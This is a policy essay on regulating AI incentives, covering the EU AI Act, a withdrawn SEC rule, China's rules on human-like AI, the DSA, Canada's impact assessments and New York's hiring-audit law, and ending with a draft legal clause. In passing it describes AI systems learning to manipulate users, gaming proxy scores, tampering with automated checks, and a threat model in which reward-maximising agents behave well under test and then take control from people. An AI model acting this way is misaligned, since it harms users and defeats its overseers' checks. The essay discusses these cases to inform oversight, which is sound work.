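The ban on manipulation covers distortion as an objective or an effect, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't require human intent, even though the article uses the word "purposefully". The guidelines recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques because these exploit the human feedback used in training. If the ban applied only when somebody at the company wanted the manipulation, it would miss nearly everything an incentive analysis finds.

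Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in the small share of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. With real users, significant harm would be likely, so the ban on manipulation could well apply. The ban on exploiting vulnerability fits less well, because being easily influenced by a chatbot is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. The tutoring program is much further from either ban. Starting another set of easy sums because the last one felt good would hardly cause a child significant harm.

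A company can violate these bans without knowing it, so it has a strong reason to check whether its system gains by impairing people's judgement. Article 5 doesn't require the company to check this or to keep a record of any attempt.

The July amendment added two bans that depend more directly on design. The bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can violate them even if the system isn't intended to produce such material, as long as its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Lawmakers limited this test to the new bans and did not extend it to manipulation.

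### The case that Article 9 already requires an incentive analysis

Supporters of this reading can point to the word "foreseeable". A provider has to identify risks it could reasonably have foreseen, even if it did not notice them. The tutoring company knows the reward formula and knows that the program chooses the exercises and sets the quiz. From this, a designer could work out in an afternoon that easy practice might raise the score. Researchers have also published enough cases of systems gaming proxies that a company can hardly claim the general problem was unforeseeable.

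The ranking of measures supports the same conclusion, because a provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and it can't remove a cause in the design without looking for one. A provider that sees only that pupils do badly in June might add a warning or more revision exercises. It would need to trace the harm back to the reward to see that the reward should change.

Article 11 also requires the technical documentation to demonstrate that the system complies and to give the authorities the information they need to assess this. If a company states an objective that plainly rewards influence over children, but reports no related risk and gives no reasoning, it's hard to see how its documentation demonstrates compliance with Article 9.

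This argument applies only where influence on people is a foreseeable source of harm. It would cover an AI tutor, which is meant to change what pupils do, but would be much weaker for the essay marker described earlier, which only has to match examiners' marks.

### The case that the method is up to the provider

Article 9 does not specify a method. A company could find the drills by asking experienced mathematics teachers to try the program, running a pilot, or carrying out a hazard analysis such as STPA. If the company then fixed the reward, penalising it for not drawing a causal influence diagram would be odd.

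Lawmakers also wrote a rule about feedback loops into Article 15, a list of data checks into Article 10, and a test based on a system's design into the new bans. A company's lawyer would argue that they would have been just as specific about requiring an account of incentives if they had wanted one.

Another obstacle is that Article 8 requires providers to comply in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". CEN and CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines this as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which doesn't necessarily include experimental research. Most tests of incentive analysis have used toy programs and simulated people. A company could fairly argue that the formal graph tests are not accepted practice, although it would struggle to argue the same about hazard analysis in general.

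Article 9 probably requires a company to identify foreseeable risks, as in the first reading, but lets it choose the method, as in the second. A company that missed drills a competent designer would have foreseen has probably breached Article 9, whatever method it used. A company that found and fixed them after talking to teachers has probably complied. No court has ruled on this because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

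Under this compromise, officials can't reject a file for lacking an incentive analysis. To reject it, they have to show that the company missed a foreseeable risk, and if that risk comes from the system's reward, they would more or less have to do the incentive analysis themselves.

### Who checks

For most Annex III uses, including education, Article 43 prescribes "internal control". The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale, but the provider must keep it for ten years, and national authorities can request it during that time.

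| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems that follow harmonised standards or common specifications in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body, or in some cases, such as police use, a public authority | 2 December 2027 |
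| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body can ask the provider for more evidence or tests, so it could ask the maker of a medical device what incentive its software has to influence patients. Nobody is in a position to ask the tutoring company that question before launch. A public school will have to assess the tutoring program's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but the school will rely largely on what the company has disclosed.

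Under Article 43(6), the Commission may extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses. It would do so through a delegated act, which lets it supplement or amend parts of a law without a new one being passed. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so the tutoring company almost certainly can't use it for a program that tracks each child's abilities. The news feed is not normally on the high-risk list, so Article 9 doesn't apply to it, but the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

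### Making the duty explicit through a standard

The Commission could clarify what the Act requires without a new law. The most detailed option is a harmonised standard, like those device makers already follow. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it requests a standard from the European standards organisations, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only after that reference is published.

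So far, the EU has published one such standard under the Act. It has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how companies manage quality, so it doesn't settle how to identify risks under Article 9.

The relevant standard is prEN 18228, the draft on AI risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafting committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. iTeh's standards catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, shows that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026 and gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. Germany scheduled its public consultation for 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

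The draft, which follows the general pattern of ISO 14971, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. A question about incentives would fit naturally in its clause on the characteristics of an AI system that relate to risk, and its annex of example hazards could include a reward that favours inflated marks. That example would not be binding, but companies tend to copy examples.

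It may be too late to add an incentive analysis to the first edition of the AI standards. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if the first round of voting is positive, they will skip the usual final vote and deal with comments from the consultation in the next edition. Someone who suggested an incentive analysis in autumn 2026 may therefore have to wait until well after the high-risk rules begin to apply.

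That delay matters because a standard can also weaken the case for an incentive analysis. Suppose the published version of prEN 18228 doesn't mention objectives, and the tutoring company follows it carefully but misses the drills. The company could argue that it should be presumed to comply with Article 9. An official could reply that the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement, and that this standard doesn't cover risks created by the objective. The official might win, but few authorities would choose such a dispute as their first case.

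Outsiders also have trouble following the drafting. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the process. A single question about incentives could also go in a less formal document, the planned checklist for AI risk management that Luxembourg's Portail Qualité includes in its list of pending documents. The checklist is a technical report, so following it wouldn't give a company any presumption of compliance, but the question could reach many companies.

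### Common specifications, guidelines and a longer Annex IV

Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards process fails, for example because the standards organisations miss their deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. The European Parliament notes that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. But the Commission can write them only if it has published no reference to a suitable standard and expects to publish none within a reasonable period. As long as prEN 18228 is on course for 2027, that condition is hard to meet.

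A company that didn't follow common specifications would have to justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which it wouldn't have to do if it departed from a standard. If the specifications included an incentive analysis, the tutoring company could still rely on a panel of teachers, but it would have to explain why the panel was at least as good.

The Commission can also publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which is quicker. It could use them to state that it expects providers of adaptive systems to consider what their systems' objectives reward. Authorities would probably follow the guidelines, but they couldn't create a duty that isn't already in Article 9, and a court could disagree with them.

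The most direct option is to amend Annex IV. Article 11(3) lets the Commission do this by delegated act when technical progress makes an amendment necessary to ensure that the documentation contains all the information needed to assess compliance. Parliament or member state governments could block the change. Point 2(b) of the annex already covers the system's objective, so the Commission would only have to require a description of what the system could influence to increase it.

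The Commission would have to justify the addition as information officials need to check compliance with existing requirements. It has a good argument that they need it for Article 9, since an official who knows only the reward formula can't easily tell whether the company has overlooked a foreseeable risk. The Commission could not use this power to ban a particular reward or to make companies remove every incentive they find. The amendment would apply only to high-risk systems, so the practice-only version of the tutor would still not be covered. The Commission has a similar power to amend Annex XI, which applies to general-purpose models.

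### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, to help show that they meet their duties under the Act. The European Parliament's research service says that following the Code doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models.

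The Code follows Annex XI closely on design choices. Its documentation form covers the main stages of training, what the developer designed the model to optimise for, and the reasons for key decisions. As with the tutoring program, a developer could fill in the form accurately without working out what the objective rewards.

The Code goes further for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their developers have to consider a model's "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, as possible sources of risk. The Code's examples include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to seek power and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Developers also have to assess four specific risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control.

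These requirements concern many of the behaviours that an incentive analysis is meant to predict, but a developer can, for example, test a finished model for manipulation and report a low rate without ever asking whether its training rewards manipulation. The next version, trained longer on the same kind of feedback, might behave differently. An incentive analysis would give the developer a reason to expect that and to test for it. The Code allows such an analysis but does not require it.

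Someone at the company would still have to be responsible for the incentive analysis. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A manager who owns the risk of manipulation could use those resources to commission the analysis before training starts, when the reward is still easy to change.

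## How to draft the duty

Article 9 of the AI Act lets companies choose how they look for risks, so a government that wants incentive analyses would have to write the duty itself. It would have to decide which systems the duty covers, when a company must do the analysis, how much of the method to prescribe, and what the company must do about a bad result. Regulators in the United States, China and the EU have already tried out answers to these questions, mostly for trading apps, chatbot companions and video feeds.

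### The SEC's proposal for brokers and advisers

The fullest attempt was the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposal *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a rule for investment advisers and for broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. Both have always had reasons to give self-serving advice. A broker paid by commission earns more when customers trade often, and an adviser who charges a percentage of the money under management earns more when a client moves savings from a workplace retirement plan into an account the adviser manages. The SEC feared that software that learns what each customer responds to could steer far more people at once in the firm's interest.

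In 2021 the SEC asked the public about game-like features and prompts in trading apps, and received more than 2,300 comments. An investor rights clinic at Pace University argued that live price alerts lead people to check their portfolios more, and then to trade more than is good for long-term savers. In 2022 the SEC settled a case against Charles Schwab, alleging that the firm's automated "no fee" portfolios held a preset share of cash because an affiliate earned guaranteed revenue from it. That case was mainly about Schwab's failure to tell clients, whereas the SEC's 2023 proposal would have required firms to look for such conflicts themselves.

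A firm would have had to:

1. Evaluate each use, or reasonably foreseeable use, of the technology with investors, and identify any conflict of interest.
2. Test the technology before first using it, before any material change, and periodically after that.
3. Decide whether a conflict puts the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
4. Eliminate any conflict that does, or neutralise its effect.
5. Keep written policies and records, and review them at least once a year.

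The SEC's duty covered conflicts of interest that nobody at the firm intended. The SEC gave the example of an algorithm that favours the firm's own funds because it compares their current, lower costs with outdated, higher costs for identical funds from competitors. An incentive analysis would probably miss this, because the fault is in a data file and the objective may be sound. In that respect the SEC's duty went further than a duty to analyse incentives.

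The SEC suggested measuring conflicts of interest with A/B tests, which compare two runs of a model that differ in a single respect. Suppose a hypothetical trading app chooses which alerts to send, and the firm earns $5 on each trade. The firm runs one version that includes this revenue in its score and one that doesn't. If customers make nine trades a month with the first and five with the second, the firm's interest accounts for four trades, or $20 a month from each customer. If the customers' investments do no better before trading costs, the firm is putting itself first. This is the same comparison as training a second tutoring program with one path cut, and it has the same weakness, because it measures only the difference that somebody thought to test.

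Some models are so opaque that even the firms using them can't tell what drives their output. The SEC treated this as a reason for more scrutiny. A firm that doesn't know whether its software takes the firm's interest into account can't know whether the software puts that interest first, so the testing requirement would have forced firms to find out. The SEC considered exempting technologies that draw on large data sets when the firm has no reason to think the data favour it, but left that exemption out of the proposed rule. That seems right, because the exemption would have let firms check less when they knew less about their software.

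### Objections to the idea, and to its breadth

Some opponents rejected a new duty. Robinhood, which runs a trading app, argued in its comment on the 2021 request that conflicts of interest were not new in finance and that investors can handle them if firms disclose them. Two trade associations for brokers and advisers generally opposed new rules on the subject.

The SEC answered that disclosure may not work for software that adapts to each customer, because an honest notice would be long, highly technical and constantly changing. The existing rules also had a gap, because an app can push people towards trading without recommending any shares. A 2019 SEC rule requires brokers to identify conflicts behind their recommendations, and then disclose, mitigate or eliminate them. But as Robinhood itself pointed out, that rule doesn't apply to apps where customers choose their own trades.

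The objection to the proposal's breadth is much stronger. The rule would have covered any method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The SEC itself said this included a spreadsheet that uses past correlations between business cycles and market returns to recommend how clients should divide their money, as well as off-the-shelf language software that helps write an advertisement. The definition excluded a web page that only shows an account balance, a chatbot that resets passwords, and a tool that predicts whether a customer would qualify for a credit card.

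An adviser with one such spreadsheet would have had to evaluate it, test it and write policies about it. A spreadsheet with a fixed formula doesn't learn from what clients do, so it can't detect that nervous clients trade more. The definition is too broad because, alongside "optimizes for", which describes a system with an objective, it lists "predicts" and "forecasts", which describe much of the software in finance. Someone could think it absurd to apply the duty to spreadsheets and still want it for a trading app that learns which alerts work.

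The SEC announced on 12 June 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, so no firm ever had to comply with it. The withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), covers 14 proposals, including one on outsourcing by advisers and one on the reliability of market computer systems. It contains no reasons for the withdrawals, only a statement that any future action would start with a new proposal.

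The SEC proposed the rule under President Biden, when Gary Gensler was chair. By the time the agency withdrew it in June 2025, Donald Trump was president and his appointee Paul Atkins ran the agency. The simplest explanation is that a new administration was dropping its predecessor's unfinished rules. The withdrawal is therefore little evidence of whether the duty would have worked, and supporters can't cite experience of it working either.

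### Which systems the duty should cover

China's interim measures on human-like AI services regulate one kind of relationship between people and AI. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a complete Japanese translation. According to another law firm, Latham & Watkins, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the measures in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July.

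The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and way of talking, and that offer the public continuing emotional contact. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational software are exempt unless they also offer such contact, so the tutoring program would be covered only if it also posed as the pupil's friend. This narrow scope excludes spreadsheets, but it also excludes other products with the same incentive. Its boundaries are also open to dispute. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures need clearer core concepts, and suggest pairing a general definition with a list of examples.

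The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, requires risk assessments from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed different size thresholds in a framework for US legislation. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

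Thresholds of that kind suit the dangers Anthropic had in mind, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. They would exempt the tutoring company, however badly its program taught, because choosing exercises for nine hundred children requires only a small model.

A better test for incentives to influence people is whether people's reactions affect the system's score. A duty could cover any system that a company trains, adjusts or selects according to what people do, say or choose in response to it. The company can check its own training records to see whether a system is covered before doing any analysis.

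| System | What its score depends on | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring program, graded or practice-only | Pupils' marks and minutes of use | Yes |
| News feed | Readers' clicks | Yes |
| Chatbot trained on ratings | People's opinions of its answers, or of an earlier version's | Yes |
| Essay marker trained on a fixed set of old scripts | Marks that examiners had already given | No |
| Adviser's spreadsheet with a fixed formula | Nothing | No |
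| The same spreadsheet, if the adviser keeps whichever version brings in more fees | Clients' payments | Yes |

The row for the practice-only tutor matters most because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves that tutor out, even though its reward is the same. An adviser who repeatedly keeps the more lucrative version is doing by hand what a training algorithm does automatically, so the last row is less harsh than it may look.

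This test would not cover a coding agent whose score comes entirely from automated checks, even if the agent learned to tamper with them. Rules for the most powerful models would have to address that case separately, and a threshold like Anthropic's makes more sense for those rules.

### When the company has to do the analysis

The main triggers in the SEC's proposal were first use and material change. China's Article 22 requires a safety assessment when a provider launches a service or adds functions, and when new technology changes the service significantly. The article doesn't expressly require the provider to finish the assessment before launch, though people often describe it that way. In practice the provider may have to finish it first, because Article 25 requires app stores to check the assessment and act against apps that break the rules, which can include refusing to list them.

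Dong and Wang want China to add an explicit risk evaluation at the start. Latham & Watkins report that separate Chinese rules from March 2026 already require ethics reviews for AI work that may pose ethical risks, with expert review for certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

China also requires a provider to carry out an assessment once its service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, a trigger the SEC's proposal lacked. A user threshold makes sense if only a few people are susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated therapy clients, a service with 900 users has about 18 susceptible users and one with 100,000 has 2,000. The incentive is the same in both services, but it does more damage in the larger one, where the company also has enough susceptible users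 to study them properly.

Large platforms in the EU must assess their risks at least once a year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A yearly report suits a feed that changes every week, but it could arrive eleven months after a change in the feed's objective.

The earliest proposed trigger comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. It sets out five principles for US legislation on the most advanced models: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the industry's pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the assessment would be due every time a company begins training such a model or starts using it internally. A powerful model can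 do harm before anyone buys it, for instance by helping to build a more dangerous successor.

The right time to examine the tutoring program's reward is the start of training, when the formula is easiest to change, even though the program poses no danger while it is inside the company's office. No test results exist at that point, so the analysis would have to come in two parts, with predictions before training and results before release.

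Requiring an analysis "every time training begins" would be unworkable for ordinary products such as news feeds, which may retrain every night. Tying the first part of the duty to a new objective would avoid this, because retraining a feed on the same objective creates no new incentive that needs analysis.

### How much of the method to prescribe

The SEC let firms choose tools suited to their technology and regulated their documentation. Firms had to describe the technology's material features, its conflicts of interest, and their processes for evaluating the technology and for judging and removing the conflicts. Because most of these requirements concern process, a firm could describe a good process, do a poor analysis, and still satisfy an examiner who checked its documents against the list.

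China's Article 23 prescribes content instead. An assessment has to concentrate on:

- safeguards
- training data
- how the service recognises and helps users in crisis
- the number of users, their ages and how long they use it
- protection for children and older people
- complaints from users and the public
- the correction of serious problems already found
- any other matter that deserves particular attention

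The list doesn't mention what the service is built to maximise, even though Article 10 restricts this. An official could ask about it under the last item, or rely on Article 9, which requires providers to have a system for auditing how their algorithms work. But a company can complete the seven named items, including users' hours, without saying whether it trained the service to increase those hours.

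The DSA comes closer to requiring an incentive analysis. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Article 34 requires platforms to consider whether and how the design of their recommender systems influences the risks they pose. The word "how" matters because a company can't answer it with a count of harmful videos and has to connect the design to the harm. But Article 34 doesn't require platforms to say what the recommender would gain from the harm, so a platform could explain that similar videos follow one another without mentioning that this keeps people watching.

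It would be too early for the duty to require a causal influence diagram with the four graph tests, because the evidence still comes mostly from toy programs and simulated people. A company that found the easy drills by talking to mathematics teachers would also fail such a requirement, simply because it had used a different method.

 

The duty can avoid both problems by listing the questions an analysis must answer and leaving the technique open. A diagram, a hazard analysis or a panel of teachers would all be acceptable if the answers were sound.

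This should also keep costs tolerable for small companies. Rismani and colleagues' lead author spent 30 to 36 hours applying one hazard technique to an image generator, and the written part of an incentive analysis for a simple tutor would probably take no longer. The main expense is testing, which can mean training several versions of the product, so a sensible rule would let a small company use simulated pupils and a short pilot.

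### What must follow from a bad finding

Under the SEC's proposal, a firm could eliminate a conflict, for example by removing its own revenue from the app's score, or keep the conflict and ensure that it left investors no worse off. Disclosing the conflict was not enough. This standard is demanding, but it applies only where the firm's interest competes with the customer's, and many incentive problems don't involve such a conflict.

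The tutoring company has an obvious commercial interest in minutes of use, which help it sell subscriptions. An SEC-style rule would make it remove minutes from the reward, but on the earlier figures drilling would still score highest because quiz marks would still count. Quiz marks are a bad proxy for learning, but counting them doesn't obviously favour the company over the pupil. The consequence should therefore depend on harm to the person, whoever profits.

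Under Article 10, China forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or lead them into addiction and dependence. But a product manager would write "increase average session length" in a specification, not "induce addiction", and the dependence comes about because lonely people have long sessions.

Almost every company already complies if "goal" means only the stated aim, but if it includes whatever the training rewards, the article could threaten any service that optimises for time spent. An incentive analysis would let officials apply the broader reading without banning all optimisation for time spent, by showing whether making users dependent is one of the main ways the service can raise its score. Article 8 offers another route, since it prohibits pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships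 suffer. Because that provision depends on the service's effects on people, officials needn't prove what anyone intended.

The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 (roughly $30,000) if people's life or health has suffered, unless another law sets a different penalty. But the authorities can also order it to stop offering the service. Quartz (2026) reported that, before the measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to withdraw tools that let users create personalised companions. So the rules evidently changed products, but it is harder to tell whether the ban on aims did this, because the same measures also bar virtual partners and relatives for minors and impose several other duties.

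The sums are much larger in the EU. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, breached the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) put the possible fine at up to 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance's 2025 turnover reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them.

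In July the Commission also acted against Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). On 6 November it made another preliminary finding against TikTok, over "rabbit holes". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of the same after each interaction, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission objected to both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. These preliminary findings are not final, and the companies can contest them.

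Article 35 of the DSA requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, but removing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay may not be effective because it leaves the system's objective unchanged. If a feed's score depends on watching time, a ban on autoplay closes one route to a higher score, and the system may learn another in the next round of training, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did. The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law, may let people switch such features off, which has the same limitation. Regulators target features because they can see them, and an incentive analysis would let them ask how the system is scored.

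In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, April 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, rather than assess them case by case. They also want governments to control the resources needed to build such agents, which choose plans by how well the plans serve a goal over a long period. Their case for a ban is an incentive analysis of the whole class. If an agent's goal is to maximise its reward and people can withhold that reward, a capable enough agent would gain by taking that ability away from them. It would also gain by behaving well until it could succeed, so tests are unlikely to expose the danger.

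That argument is persuasive where a failure would be irreversible and the system could recognise a test. Neither condition applies to a fractions tutor. But the tutor does plan over a long period if its reward covers a whole school term, so a ban based on the planning horizon alone would include it. The ban would have to rely almost entirely on the words "sufficiently capable" to separate the tutor from systems that meet both conditions. Drafters would need to define those words using something they can measure before a system exists, probably computing power or other inputs to training.

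According to Stanton, Amodei's outline would let the government block the release, training or internal use of an advanced model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The outline mainly lists biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so it would not cover a feed that entrenches its readers' political views. Combining a power to block with a fair procedure could also work for ordinary products, with tighter limits on what officials may do.

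### A model clause

A duty built from these pieces might read as follows.

> 1. This duty applies to a provider that trains, adjusts or selects an AI system according to what people do, say or choose in response to that system or an earlier version of it.
> 2. The provider must write an incentive analysis before it first trains the system on a new objective, and must add test results before the system goes on sale or into public use.
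> 3. The analysis must state everything that raises the system's score, including any standard the provider uses to choose between versions.
> 4. The analysis must list each way the system could raise its score by influencing people. For each, it must give the expected size of the effect, the people most exposed, a prediction that a test could refute, and the test's result. The provider must give evidence for leaving out any way that a competent designer would have considered.
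> 5. The provider may use any method that produces these findings.
> 6. If such influence is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, the provider must change the design so that the influence no longer raises the system's score. If that is not technically feasible, the provider must show by testing that the harm stays below a limit it justified in advance. A warning to users is not enough.
> 7. The provider must give the analysis to the authority on request. The authority may block or suspend a system that does not meet this duty, and must give written reasons.

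Paragraph 1 in effect keeps "optimizes for" from the SEC's definition and drops "predicts" and "forecasts". The word "selects" covers a company that tests two versions of its app each month and keeps the one that held users longer. Without that word, the company could truthfully declare that its code contains no objective of holding users longer.

Paragraph 2 requires the predictions before training so that the company can't fit them to the results. It also allows time for a pilot between the two deadlines.

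Paragraph 3 refers to the score rather than the purpose because a company can too easily describe its purpose in flattering terms. The tutoring company could say its purpose is "helping every child to love mathematics", and nobody could prove otherwise, but the formula in its training records is quiz marks plus 0.2 points a minute.

Paragraph 4 requires a separate entry for each route because companies would otherwise average them. Isola points out that TikTok's 2025 risk report gave a single set of ratings to a whole category of "Online Engagement Risks". The entry on the people most exposed is there because of the therapy chatbot that gave nearly everyone proper advice but encouraged a susceptible few to do harm. The last sentence puts the burden of proof on the company for anything missing, since the easiest way to keep an incentive out of the analysis is to leave an arrow out of the diagram.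 That sentence refers to a competent designer so that a company doesn't have to rebut every far-fetched theory an official might propose.

Paragraph 5 protects the company that relied on its panel of teachers. If researchers later show that one technique finds more problems than the others, a technical standard can recommend it without any change to the clause.

Paragraph 6 lets companies keep some incentives to influence people, because banning them all would outlaw teaching. The tutoring program may keep its incentive to improve understanding and its small incentive to hold pupils' attention, but it may no longer gain from drills that leave children unable to solve a new problem. On the earlier figures, replacing the Friday quiz with an independent exam would satisfy the paragraph. The fallback about a limit is the weak point, because companies will be tempted to call a change infeasible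 when it is only expensive. The term "significant harm" will also need examples, including at least one about education.

Paragraph 7 requires companies to hand over the analysis on request because few authorities could read one for every system on the market. A more ambitious legislature could follow China and make app stores check that an analysis exists before they list a product. That would catch companies that had written nothing, but it would not replace expert review. The requirement for written reasons reflects Amodei's concern about arbitrary decisions and gives the company something specific to appeal against. The clause sets no fine because the right amount depends on the surrounding law, but a fixed sum on the Chinese scale would be less than a large platform earns from advertising in an hour.

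## How to judge an analysis that a company submits

Under the model clause, an official can ask the tutoring company for its incentive analysis and block the program if the analysis is inadequate. The official then has to judge a document written by people who know the product far better, and whose employer would lose money if they reported a serious problem. Governments have some experience with such documents, because several already make organisations describe the effects of their own automated systems, and outsiders have checked some of these descriptions.

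### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any tool used for an administrative decision about a client, and departments must publish the final assessment before the tool goes into production. The organisations that have done so include the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

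The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, has 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points has 15% deducted from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, from Level I (up to 25%, little or no impact) to Level IV (above 75%, very high impact).

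Suppose a benefits office scores 90 out of 169 for a tool that decides which claims to examine, which is 53%, or Level III. If the office also earns 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 76.5, which is 45%, or Level II. Higher levels require stricter peer review and more human involvement, and at Levels III and IV a person has to make the final decision. A peer review guide from the Government of Canada requires review from Level II upwards, with at least one expert at Levels II and III.

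None of the tool's published descriptions of these areas mentions what the system is set to maximise. The algorithm questions cover whether the system can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning in use, and how it uses protected characteristics. The project questions come closest, because they cover the department's own performance targets. If the benefits office rewarded its system for claims closed per hour, the system might score higher by steering staff towards claims they can refuse quickly. The office could fill in the whole form accurately without noticing this. Adding a question about the objective to the algorithm area would hardly change the level, because that area carries only 9% of the risk points.

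The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for questions about mitigation, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on questions about risk it lets a department lower its score by not knowing how its own system works. The SEC's proposal for brokers treated such ignorance as a reason for more scrutiny, and an incentive analysis should too.

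Canada got the timing right, because a department completes the assessment when design begins and again before production, to check that the answers still describe the system it built. But the form takes little thought. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an older version with about 80 questions took "at least 35 minutes", whereas Rismani and colleagues' lead author needed at least 30 hours for one hazard technique. The government knows about some of the weaknesses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

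### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify the people they screen. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

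In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

The students couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside several other things can conclude that the law doesn't apply, post nothing, and be indistinguishable from an employer that uses no software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

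Nearly all the published audits that researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover its tool. We can therefore learn very little about hiring tools in general from the published audits.

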